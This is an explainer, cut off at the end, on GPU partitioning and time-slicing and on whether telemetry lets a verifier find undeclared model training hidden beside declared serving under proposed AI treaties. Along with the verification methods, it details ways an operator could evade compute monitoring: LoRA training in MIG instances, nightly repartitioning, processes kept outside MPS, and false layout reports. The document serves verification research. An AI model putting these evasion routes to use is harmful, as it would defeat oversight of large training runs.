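# GPU partitioning and time-slicing: can telemetry find training that shares a chip with serving?

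## Training, serving and the question of telling them apart on one chip

GPU partitioning and time-slicing are ways of running several programs on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most AI developers use to train and run their models. Partitioning gives each program its own part of the chip, while time-slicing lets programs take turns using the whole chip. Both get more work out of expensive hardware, but they also make it harder to tell from a chip's telemetry (measurements of its activity such as power, temperature, clock speed and utilization) whether someone is training a model on it, a task that recurs in proposals for regulating AI. If a chip answers customers' requests and trains a model during the same minute, it produces one set of readings for both jobs.

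Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model to answer requests. The operator runs the chip, the verifier checks what the operator runs on it, and declared work is work the operator has told the verifier about. The hard case is undeclared training on the same chip as declared serving.

### The three phases of a training step

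The hardware handles a language model as a stack of large matrices whose entries are the weights, or parameters. A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chip multiplies a batch of text, encoded as numbers, through the matrices and measures the error in the model's predictions. The backward pass goes through the matrices in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which describes how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the weights, and the next step begins.

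The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this ratio from a single layer. Suppose the layer multiplies an N×P matrix A of inputs, one row per token (a word or piece of a word), by a P×M matrix B of weights, giving C = AB. That takes 2NPM floating-point operations (FLOPs), one multiplication and one addition for each term. If L is the error, the backward pass computes two more products of the same size. One is Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), the gradient for the layer's own weights. The other is (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which carries the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, two forward and four backward, while serving takes two.

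Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the extra arithmetic in training as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide it, because more arithmetic uses more energy. The constraint is real, but training takes three times as much arithmetic as serving only when compared per token. A chip that serves three times as many tokens as another chip trains on does the same amount of arithmetic, so total arithmetic alone does little to distinguish training from serving.

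The optimizer update uses the chip differently. The chip reads each weight, its gradient and usually some running averages from memory, does a few operations and writes the results back. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that an NVIDIA H200 GPU draws. They expect this phase to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Power dips briefly during the update, and they regard this dip as training's most distinctive feature.

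Training also fills memory, because the chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, for the backward pass to reuse. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, trained on batches of four million tokens, How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing all the activations would take roughly 84 terabytes. Engineers avoid this by storing a fraction of them and recomputing the rest, which saves memory but requires even more arithmetic.

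### Serving: prefill and decode

Serving runs only the forward pass, with no gradients or optimizer. It has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate vectors for every token in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model, but the chip reuses the cached vectors instead of processing the earlier text again.

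The two phases strain different parts of the chip. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* uses the example of Google's TPU v5e, an AI accelerator that can do 1.97 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second and read 8.2 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, or about 240 FLOPs per byte. Multiplying a batch of tokens by a large matrix of 16-bit weights takes roughly as many FLOPs per byte as there are tokens in the batch. The work is therefore compute-bound (limited by the arithmetic units) above about 240 tokens and memory-bound (limited by how fast the chip reads memory) below that. A prompt of several hundred tokens exceeds the threshold by itself. Decode adds only one token per request, so reaching the threshold takes about 240 simultaneous requests, each with its own cache. In the textbook's analysis, attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier ones, stays memory-bound throughout decode,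 at about one FLOP per byte regardless of batch size. The threshold varies with the chip and the number format, but the same reasoning applies to GPUs.

Serving can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. For example, the 13 billion weights of Llama 2 13B take up 26 GB in 16-bit precision, and each conversation of 8,192 tokens adds a 6.7 GB cache. With eight such conversations in progress on eight TPU v5e chips, each decode step takes at least about 12 milliseconds by the textbook's formula, nearly all of it spent reading memory. At the chips' rated speed, the arithmetic would take under 0.2 milliseconds.

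Training and serving are hard for a verifier to tell apart because their phases are similar. Prefill is nearly the same computation as the forward pass of training, and decode and the optimizer update are both limited by bandwidth. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) call separating large training runs from other AI work at the chip level a difficult problem because both consist of basic arithmetic. Training differs from serving in its backward pass and in the regular order in which its phases recur.

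Reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, blurs even that distinction, because much of each step consists of generating the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way, produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions in each of its 10,400 steps. Generating those answers involves the same prefill and decode as serving, and the weights change only after the answers are generated.

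### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs far more memory than the model itself. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, estimates that a model with seven billion weights needs about 14 GB for the weights in 16-bit precision and 56 GB for the two running averages that Adam, a common optimizer, keeps for each weight. Gradients and an optional high-precision copy of the weights can add tens of gigabytes, and activations take more. An H200 has 141 GB, so full fine-tuning of even this modest model leaves little room on the chip for anything else.

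Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed for training by freezing the model and training small added matrices. It replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant. If W is N×N, then B is N×R and A is R×N, with the rank R much smaller than N. Training needs gradients and optimizer averages only for A and B, which together form an adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, reports 0.7 billion trainable parameters for a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and about three million at rank 1. At Adam's usual eight bytes per parameter, the averages take 5.6 GB at rank 256 and 24 MB at rank 1, compared with 64 GB for full fine-tuning of the same model.

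The saving in arithmetic is smaller. LoRA skips the gradient for W, but the error still has to pass back through W to reach the earlier layers. By Thinking Machines' count, LoRA reduces the multiply-adds per matrix from 3N² to 2N² + 6NR, slightly more than two thirds of the original. The optimizer update shrinks to almost nothing, but the backward pass still takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass and still needs stored activations.

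LoRA matters here because its hardware needs are close to those of serving. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as generating text from the same model, while LoRA fits on a layout only slightly larger than the one for generation. Common serving engines already hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them in the same batch. LoRA is also too capable for a verifier to dismiss. In the company's experiments, it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It falls behind when the data exceed what the adapter can hold, as in pre-training, the initial training of a model on a very large body of text. A developer could therefore plausibly modify an existing model on a chip that is busy serving, but such a chip is poorly suited to training a new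 model from scratch.

### Sharing in time and in space

A GPU consists of many copies of one compute unit, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor (SM), connected to a common memory. When programs share the chip in time, they take turns using all the SMs for short intervals. Their data can stay in memory throughout, so switching between them need not involve reloading a model. When programs share the chip in space, they run simultaneously on different SMs or use spare capacity within the same ones. NVIDIA supports this with fixed hardware partitions, called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), and with software called Multi-Process Service (MPS). Training and serving are co-located when they reside on one chip during the same period, however they share it.

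Operators have good commercial reasons to run training and serving on the same chip. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 GPUs cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, and decode can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Demand for serving also rises and falls, and an operator who promises fast replies has to keep spare capacity for the peaks. Training can use that capacity when demand is low because no user is waiting for its next token. Its progress depends on the total processed over hours or days, so a one-second pause does no harm. The obstacles are memory capacity, which favors LoRA, and interference, since a training job that holds the SMs or the memory bus when serving needs them slows replies to customers.

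An honest operator may therefore train and serve on one chip, so the practice is not a sign of concealment. A dishonest operator can do the same. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests a case in which hidden training runs as a second process and uses the capacity that declared inference leaves spare. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, argue that GPU virtualization, including MIG and MPS, obscures low-level telemetry and prevents a verifier from attributing a chip's use to anyone. How far this is true depends on how the chip is shared.

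### Why agreements would need the distinction

Several proposals for governing AI would limit large training runs while leaving existing models in service. The most detailed is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Models that predate the agreement could stay in use, but training them further with more than 10²³ FLOPs would be illegal. Monitors would first establish whether a chip is running inference on an existing AI or training a new one. No such treaty is in force, but from October 2023 to January 2025 a United States executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs.

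Switching the chips off would avoid the problem, but Scher and Thiergart keep that option for emergencies. They otherwise reject it as too costly, since AI systems may by then be producing great economic value or supporting critical services. If the chips stay on for permitted work, somebody has to check that they do nothing else.

A single chip poses little risk of crossing thresholds of this size. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOPs and two years to reach 10²⁴. A verifier still has reason to look for training that uses only part of a chip, because it can add up across a large fleet. On the same assumptions, a hidden run using a quarter of the capacity of each of 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOPs in under five days. That estimate ignores the traffic between chips. A real run of this kind would need a lot of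 it, and the draft treaty would allow inspectors to restrict it.

Telling training from serving also doesn't show whether a particular use of a model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that checking for harmful inference, such as AI systems doing AI research, would be much harder than checking for training, but they judged the problem manageable based on what models could do in August 2025.

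### Who watches, and with what

Two settings recur in the research, and they differ in who controls the machine. In the cloud setting, a provider rents out GPUs and monitors its tenants, who control their own programs but not the underlying operating system or hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as intermediaries for regulators, using data that many already collect for billing and maintenance to classify what customers run. Much of this task is easy at large scale, because renting tens of thousands of linked accelerators for months suggests training. Co-location weakens that clue, because a tenant with a large, declared serving business has an innocent reason to rent the same chips.

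In the second setting, an outside verifier checks the owner of the hardware, which may be a company or a state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task in two: confirming that declared uses of compute are what the owner says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The owner controls the whole software stack and can schedule work as it likes, so the verifier also has to ask whether the measurements are genuine. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would send inspectors on site, and four include measurements both on the chip and from outside it.

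Evidence can come from three sources. Built-in counters report measurements such as power, temperature and utilization through the chip's own software, without appreciably slowing the work in progress. Test programs are small computations that the verifier sends to the chip and times, since a busy chip takes longer to finish them. External probes, such as a current sensor clamped around the power cable, measure the chip from outside and can take millions of samples a second.

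A probe on the power cable measures roughly the sum of the power drawn by all the programs on the chip, and it cannot separate one program's share from another's. If two programs share the chip in space, their demands overlap at every instant. If they share it in time, only one runs at any instant, but a meter that reports once a second may average dozens of turns into a single number. Serving can also be active when a training step goes quiet for its optimizer update, filling in the dip that would have revealed the training. Can a verifier who sees only the sum tell that one of the programs is training?

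## Multi-Instance GPU: fixed partitions with their own memory

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the strictest form of GPU sharing NVIDIA offers. The hardware divides the chip into up to seven instances, each with its own SMs and memory, so a program in one instance runs as if it had a small GPU to itself. MIG arrived in 2020 with the A100, and NVIDIA advertises it for running training and inference side by side. The fixed sizes help a verifier because they limit how large a model any one program can train.

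### Slices, instances and profiles

MIG mode divides a data-center GPU into seven SM slices and eight memory slices. The *Concepts* chapter of NVIDIA's MIG guide defines an SM slice as roughly a seventh of the chip's SMs, and a memory slice as roughly an eighth of its memory capacity, memory bandwidth and cache.

An administrator combines slices into a GPU instance, then creates at least one compute instance inside it for programs to run on. A single compute instance can take all the SMs of its GPU instance. If there are several, each has its own SMs, but they share the GPU instance's memory, bandwidth and cache.

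The administrator can choose only from the driver's short list of profiles. Each profile's name gives the number of SM slices and the amount of memory, so a 3g.20gb instance has three SM slices and 20 GB. No profile has five or six SM slices. Instances can also start only at certain positions. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (Ting, Chou and colleagues, 2025) lists these for a 40 GB A100, with the memory slices numbered from 0 to 7. A 4g instance can start only at 0, a 3g instance at 0 or 4, and a 2g instance at 0, 2 or 4. A chip can therefore have four free slices in a row and still have no room for a 4g instance.

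Suppose an operator divides this A100 into a 4g.20gb instance for serving and a 3g.20gb instance for other work. The serving instance gets memory slices 0 to 3, and the other gets 4 to 7. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG* lists 56 SMs for the first and 42 for the second. The A100 has 108 SMs, so ten go unused.

The operator now wants to replace the 3g instance with two smaller ones. Once the program in it has stopped, the operator destroys the instance and creates a 2g.10gb instance with 28 SMs on memory slices 4 and 5, and a 1g.5gb instance with 14 SMs on slice 6. Serving continues throughout, but the 5 GB of memory in slice 7 is left unused.

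Newer chips keep the same proportions with more memory. The table combines the profiles in NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* with those for the B300 in NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types*.

| SM slices | Memory slices | A100 (40 GB) | H100 (80 GB) | H200 | B200 | B300 | Most per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1g.5gb | 1g.10gb | 1g.18gb | 1g.23gb | 1g.34gb | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1g.10gb | 1g.20gb | 1g.35gb | 1g.45gb | 1g.67gb | 4 |
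| 2 | 2 | 2g.10gb | 2g.20gb | 2g.35gb | 2g.45gb | 2g.67gb | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3g.20gb | 3g.40gb | 3g.71gb | 3g.90gb | 3g.135gb | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4g.20gb | 4g.40gb | 4g.71gb | 4g.90gb | 4g.135gb | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 7g.40gb | 7g.80gb | 7g.141gb | 7g.180gb | 7g.269gb | 1 |

NVIDIA also lists its Rubin generation as supporting up to seven instances, but its table of instance sizes stops at Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the B300.

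The sevenths are approximate. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the instances of a 96 GB H100 with 132 SMs in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*. The smallest instance has 16 SMs, so dividing the chip into seven leaves 20 SMs, or 15 percent, idle. A 3g instance has 60 SMs and a 4g instance only 64. The memory shares are closer to their nominal size. One slice delivers 406 GiB a second, compared with 3,175 for the whole chip.

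The software determines how much work an operator has to interrupt to change the layout. Ting and colleagues describe replacing one idle instance while its neighbors keep running. In clusters managed by Kubernetes, widely used software for assigning jobs to machines, operators typically have to clear the whole GPU first. Kim, Yeom and Kim (2025), in *Flex-MIG*, timed this kind of change at 100 to 120 seconds, plus a few seconds each to save and reload the interrupted jobs. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes a newer optional feature that creates and removes partitions on demand. Changing the layout requires administrator rights by default, so a cloud provider can withhold them from its tenants, but an owner who runs its own machines already has them.

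### What the instances still share

Each GPU instance has exclusive use of its SMs, its memory, its path to that memory and its part of the L2 cache, which sits between the SMs and memory. A training job that saturates the memory bandwidth of one instance can't take bandwidth from a serving job in another, and a crash in one doesn't stop the other.

This isolation is good for customers, but it weakens one of the verifier's tools, the timed test program. Inside a MIG instance, the program competes with workloads in other instances for very few resources, so its running time provides little evidence of what they are doing.

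The instances still share the power supply. NVIDIA's example of an H100 split into two instances shows the memory and SMs of each, but only one power reading for the whole chip, 141 watts against a limit of 700. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) says such a reading is hard to divide among instances because the hardware lacks support for it. If the instances together reach the power limit, the chip slows down to stay under it, so a heavy job in one instance can delay the others. Schieffer and colleagues identify this throttling as the main form of interference under MIG.

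All instances also share the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Ting and colleagues warn that one job can use enough of the link's bandwidth to slow the others. The GPU also has to translate the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones, and it keeps recent translations in three levels of small caches called TLBs. According to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), MIG divides the first two levels among the instances but leaves the third shared. A program that touches many scattered addresses can therefore push out other instances' translations and force the chip to look them up again.

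Ordinary jobs interfere only mildly through these channels. Kim and colleagues built a simulator from the running times of individual jobs and had to lengthen every job by 6 percent to match a real server running several at once. A verifier might notice declared serving slow down by a few percent when a neighboring instance becomes busy, but another serving job could cause the same slowdown.

### What training fits in an instance

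Memory is the tightest limit on what a program can train in an instance. In mixed-precision training, the chip does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but updates a 32-bit copy of the weights. With the Adam optimizer, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for the 32-bit copy and eight for Adam's two running averages.

A 40 GB instance, with half the memory of an 80 GB H100, can therefore hold at most 2.5 billion parameters, before counting activations. The smallest instance on that chip can hold about 0.6 billion. The limits for half the memory and the smallest instance are 4.4 billion and 1.1 billion on an H200, and 8.4 billion and 2.1 billion on a B300. Full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model would just fit in half a B300's memory, with about 7 GB left for activations.

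These limits are somewhat flexible. Without the 32-bit copy, the requirement falls to 12 bytes per parameter, so the 40 GB instance holds 3.3 billion parameters. An operator can also keep part of the data in the CPU's memory. Schieffer and colleagues propose this for jobs slightly too large for their instance, on a machine whose CPU and GPU are connected by a link of up to 450 GB a second in each direction. That rated speed is about the same as that of a single slice's own memory. Most servers connect the CPU and GPU over PCIe, which is much slower.

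LoRA's smaller memory needs change the calculation. *PLoRA* (2025), a system for training several adapters at once, states the constraint as

M_base + Σ M_lora,k ≤ c × M_GPU

M_base is the memory for the frozen model, which all the adapters share. M_lora,k is the memory for the k-th adapter with its gradients and activations, and c is a safety factor that allows for wasted space.

An eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in 16-bit precision. The 0.7 billion parameters of a rank-256 adapter take another 11 GB at 16 bytes each. In a 40 GB instance, that leaves about 13 GB for activations and a safety margin. If the program keeps only one vector per token for each of the model's 32 layers and recomputes everything else, the activations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens need about 2 GB, plus some working space. At rank 1, the adapter and its optimizer averages take about 50 MB, and the whole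 job could fit in the smallest instance of a B300.

Experiments on hardware of similar size support this arithmetic. *LoRA-PAR* (2025) reports LoRA training on a single NVIDIA L20, which has 48 GB of memory. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one pass of ordinary fine-tuning took less than an hour, and one pass of reinforcement learning took about 13 hours. The same recipe raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to 82 percent, from 62 percent for the original model when given one worked example. Half an H200 has more memory than an L20, so a partition of that size can hold training that substantially changes what a model can do.

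The evidence for the smallest instances comes from smaller models. Schieffer and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in a 12 GB instance of their H100 and ran inference on an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B in an instance of the same size.

A partition's speed also limits the training it can do. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 would need about 16 weeks to reach 10²² FLOPs, the draft treaty's threshold for approval. A 3g instance, with 60 of the H100's 132 SMs, would need about 35 weeks if speed rises in proportion to the number of SMs. A single partition could fine-tune a model many times without coming near that threshold, but a large training run would have to combine many partitions.

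### Training across several instances

When several GPUs train copies of one model, they must combine their gradients at every step so that each copy gets the same update. They usually do this with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips.

MIG restricts the use of both NVLink and NCCL. RAPIDS's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, a guide from a data-science software project, describes NVLink as unavailable in MIG mode. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* lists NCCL as unsupported. With driver R570, instances on the same GPU can exchange data directly, but instances on different GPUs still cannot. A network card can still read and write an instance's memory through GPUDirect RDMA, which leaves one fast route out of the chip.

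MIG also blocks a shortcut for passing newly trained weights to a serving program. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning on language models, the trainer and the serving engine can share a GPU. After a LoRA update, the trainer uses CUDA IPC to give the engine a handle to the adapter in GPU memory. NVIDIA supports CUDA IPC between compute instances in the same GPU instance, but not between GPU instances. If the trainer and engine were in separate GPU instances, they would have to transfer the adapter by a slower route, such as through the CPU's memory. This would matter little because adapters are small. In 16-bit precision, the one for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 6 MB at rank 1 and 1.4 GB at rank 256.

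Flex-MIG lifts part of the restriction on joint training. Kim and colleagues wanted to run one job across several small instances, so that operators wouldn't have to change a chip's layout whenever a larger job arrived. Standard NCCL doesn't allow this because it identifies each GPU by its PCIe bus address. All instances of a chip share that address, so NCCL treats them as duplicates and stops. They modified NCCL to identify each instance separately and to exchange data through the server's CPU memory. They then left each 40 GB A100 permanently divided into six 1g.5gb instances and one 1g.10gb instance, and assigned each job as many instances as it needed.

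The simulator used job timings from a server with two A100s to compare Flex-MIG with other ways of managing partitions. Flex-MIG shortened the time to finish a set of jobs by up to 17 percent, but individual jobs ran slightly slower. In training-only sets, each job ran about 4 percent longer on average, and never more than 10 percent longer, than under a system that remade partitions to fit. The jobs spent 11 percent less time waiting to start. In most mixtures of training and serving, jobs ran 7 to 10 percent longer.

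The models in these tests were small: the largest language model was BERT-Base, with about 110 million parameters, and most of the others were image classifiers. Kim and colleagues exclude large language models and long pre-training runs because such jobs already fill a whole GPU or need several. A large job gains nothing from running on seven rejoined slices instead of the undivided chip, and it loses the use of some SMs and of NVLink.

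Kim and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the penalty would grow with scale. The gap between one large instance and several small ones widened as models grew, because each step involved more communication. The 16-bit gradients of BERT-Base take about 0.2 GB, while those of an eight-billion-parameter model take 16 GB. Jobs also slowed when more of their instances were on the same chip, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a saturated PCIe link.

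LoRA largely avoids this problem too. Instances would only have to exchange the adapter's gradients, which are the same size as the adapter. Several instances could train one adapter together if each had enough memory for its own copy of the frozen model.

The communication limits therefore matter most if an operator hides a large pre-training run in a fraction of each of 10,000 chips. If those fractions were MIG instances, the run would have to send its gradients over PCIe and the data-center network, without NVLink. Combining gradients less often would ease this constraint, but the run would still be slower and more complicated than one on whole chips. MIG is much better suited to many separate fine-tuning jobs, each in its own instance.

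### What a verifier can learn from the layout

A verifier can use the layout to calculate the largest training job that any one instance can hold. If an 80 GB H100 is divided into seven 1g.10gb instances, none of them can hold an eight-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, even for LoRA. Each instance can fully train a model of at most about 0.6 billion parameters. The same layout on a B300 rules out much less, because each of the seven instances has 34 GB and could hold a LoRA job on an eight-billion-parameter model. A verifier would have to recalculate the limits for every generation of chips.

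The layout can also expose a mismatch with the declared work. An operator who declares a small serving job but keeps a second instance with half the chip's memory should be able to explain what it is for. The explanation may be innocent, such as spare capacity for busy periods or the limited choice of instance sizes. For example, a job that needs 25 GB on a 40 GB A100 has to take the whole chip, because the next smaller instance has only 20 GB.

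The layout describes the chip only at the moment of inspection. NVIDIA suggests using seven instances for inference during the day and reconfiguring them into one large instance for training at night. An inspector who looked only at noon would see seven serving instances and could not tell how the chip was used at night. The instances also disappear whenever the machine restarts, so a gap in the record is not suspicious in itself. To rely on the size limits, a verifier would need a continuous log of the layout, and in a Kubernetes cluster that creates partitions on demand, that log could contain many legitimate changes.

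An owner who controls the driver could also report a false layout. A method that Schieffer and colleagues used to count SMs offers a partial check. Their test program runs blocks that each fully occupy one SM for a fixed time. As long as there are no more blocks than SMs, the blocks all finish together. An extra block has to wait for a free SM, which doubles the running time. The researchers added blocks until this happened, and their counts matched the driver's in every case.

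A verifier with permission to run this test could confirm the size of an instance without trusting the driver's report. Running it in all the declared instances at once could, in principle, also show whether any SM slices were missing. On the A100 divided into 4g and 3g instances, the test should count 56 and 42 SMs, which leaves no slice for an undeclared third instance. The operator would have to pause its work during the test, and the result would not show what ran before or afterwards.

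Even an accurate, continuous record of the layout would not show which programs run inside each instance. NVIDIA allows operators to run MPS within an instance, so an instance that an operator has declared for serving can also run a training process without changing the layout.

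## Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service: several programs on an undivided chip

On a chip without MIG partitions, every program can use all the SMs and all the memory. NVIDIA's driver time-slices the programs unless the operator turns on MPS. Neither method sets fixed size limits as MIG does, and the two produce different patterns in the chip's power and current.

### Contexts and turns

A program that uses the GPU first creates a context, its private state on the chip. The context holds the hardware resources the program needs to manage memory and launch work, according to the *Architecture* chapter of NVIDIA's MPS guide. The program then queues data copies and kernels. A kernel is a single piece of GPU work, such as one matrix multiplication.

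Only kernels from the same context can run side by side. The GPU's scheduler gives each context the whole chip in turn, so a kernel that needs only a few SMs leaves the rest idle until its turn ends. Schieffer and colleagues note that one program's data copies may still overlap with another's kernels.

*Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the GPU switches programs when a turn ends. The GPU's command processor interrupts the SMs partway through their kernels, and a software handler saves each SM's state, about 200 KB, to the GPU's main memory. The next program's kernel then restores its own state and resumes where it stopped.

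For an H100 with 132 SMs, that state comes to about 26 MB. At the chip's full memory bandwidth, saving it would take about 8 microseconds, and restoring the next program's state would take about as long. Stopping the kernels and starting new ones adds more time. *GPREEMPT* (2025), a system for interrupting GPU work when an urgent job arrives, switches within 40 microseconds, partly by starting the switch while the urgent job is still preparing its data.

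Turns are much longer than that. Red Hat's *GPU Timeslicing* gives 2 milliseconds for the short setting and 10 milliseconds for the medium one. Kubernetes' *time slicing* also offers a long setting and the driver's default. Shorter turns reduce each program's wait but make the chip switch more often.

Serving and training normally have to fit in GPU memory together. Schieffer and colleagues found that each time-sliced process also uses about 600 MB for its context. If the programs don't fit, the driver can move data to and from the CPU's memory on demand, but this is extremely slow. When Shen and colleagues ran a 14.8 GB coding model and an 8.5 GB chatbot on a 16 GB GPU, the coding model slowed by a factor of 113 and the chatbot's response time rose by a factor of 135. Their system instead predicts which data each program will need in its next turn and moves it all at once, which cut the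 chatbot's response time by a factor of about 47 compared with on-demand transfers. A verifier therefore can't treat the chip's memory capacity as a hard limit on co-located training, although moving data in and out still takes time.

### How MPS runs programs together

To use MPS, the operator starts a background control program, which launches a server when the first client program connects. The CUDA driver, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU, checks for the control program whenever a program starts, so existing programs need no changes. On GPUs since the Volta generation of 2017, clients submit kernels directly to the hardware, and the server only manages their shared resources. Each client keeps its own address space, but kernels from different clients can run at the same time, even on the same SM.

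The operator can limit what each client uses. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes a thread percentage, which caps a client's share of the SMs, and a memory limit, beyond which allocations fail. The thread percentage doesn't reserve particular SMs, so a client capped at 30 percent may run on any 30 percent of them, and other clients can use the same ones. MPS also has two priority levels, which the driver treats only as hints. By default, one server supports up to 60 client contexts on each GPU.

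These controls don't divide the L2 cache or the memory bandwidth, so a training job's optimizer update can slow a serving job's decode even when the two jobs use different SMs. Voigtländer, Giffels and colleagues (2025) also report in *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* that jobs can sometimes exceed their caps until the system detects the violation. They work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which runs MPS on a cluster for particle physics.

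Newer versions of MPS can also give each client exclusive SMs, in blocks of eight on the H100 and later chips. Other clients can't use these SMs even when they are idle. This is a little like MIG, but the clients still compete for cache and bandwidth.

Faults spread more easily than under MIG. If one client's kernel causes a fatal GPU fault, every client on that GPU receives the error and has to exit, so a bug in a training job can stop a serving job on the same GPU. The server rejects new clients until all the existing ones have exited. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* describes a partial remedy from driver version r610 onward. With exclusive SMs, the driver can identify which client caused certain faults and stop only that one.

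For this reason, Schieffer and colleagues consider MPS unsuitable for sharing a GPU among different users. A cloud provider is therefore unlikely to run two customers' programs on one GPU under MPS, but a customer that rents a whole GPU can use MPS to run two of its own. Unlike changing the MIG layout, starting the MPS control program doesn't require administrator rights.

### Which programs a monitor can see

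MPS makes it harder for a provider to see what is running. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tools, including NVML, the software interface for reading a GPU's built-in counters, attribute all the clients' activity to the MPS server. A provider who lists the active GPU processes sees one server instead of a serving engine and a training job. Voigtländer and colleagues could track the memory assigned to each job with some extra effort, but could only roughly estimate its share of GPU utilization.

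The MPS control program has a better list, which gives each client's process number and command. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Interface*, which operators have to select, adds memory accounting and an audit log. The log is off by default. A provider that runs the control program itself could collect these records. An outside verifier would have to trust software that the owner controls, and a command's name is weak evidence of what the program does.

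Even an honest list of MPS clients can leave out programs that use the chip. Voigtländer and colleagues point out that a program that doesn't connect to MPS keeps a separate context and takes turns with the whole MPS group. They use this to run small monitoring programs, which would otherwise have to wait for the main jobs to finish. A training job could run outside the group in the same way, so a verifier would need to compare the client list with the driver's list of processes.

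### Green contexts

Green contexts let a single program divide the SMs among its kernels. The program assigns particular SMs to each green context it creates, and a kernel launched in that context can run only on those SMs. NVIDIA introduced the feature in CUDA 12.4 and made it easier to use in CUDA 13.1. NVIDIA's *Green Contexts* gives the example of a long-running kernel that occupies every SM when an urgent one arrives. If the program confines the long-running kernel to 80 percent of the SMs, the urgent one can start immediately on the rest.

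A program could use the same method to keep some SMs free for decode while training runs on the others. The kernels don't need to change. On the H100 and later chips, the smallest share is eight SMs, and shares grow in steps of eight. This allows finer divisions than MIG's seven slices.

Green contexts divide only the SMs and the queues that feed them, so memory remains shared. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested them in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board with eight SMs. They found no measurable loss of throughput from the feature itself, and average power rose with the number of SMs assigned. These results may not carry over to a data-center GPU, which has more than a hundred SMs and a different memory system.

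The separation can also be weaker than it looks. In *Green-context SM provisioning vs the primary context*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes giving eight of a GPU's 36 SMs to urgent work. Kernels from the program's ordinary context still ran on those eight, and the urgent work's 95th-percentile time rose from 0.59 to 2.97 milliseconds. When the user moved the other kernels into a second green context with the remaining SMs, the interference almost disappeared.

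For a verifier, the main difference from MPS is that training and serving can run in the same process, in which case even a complete list of processes would not separate them.

### What each method costs

The clearest direct comparison of MIG, MPS and time-slicing comes from mobile networks. In *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC*, Villa, Belgiovine and colleagues (2025) ran the signal processing of a 5G base station on a GH200, which combines an H100 GPU with a CPU. A second, much smaller program on the same GPU analyzed each block of incoming radio data. The researchers measured each configuration for 60 seconds under all three methods.

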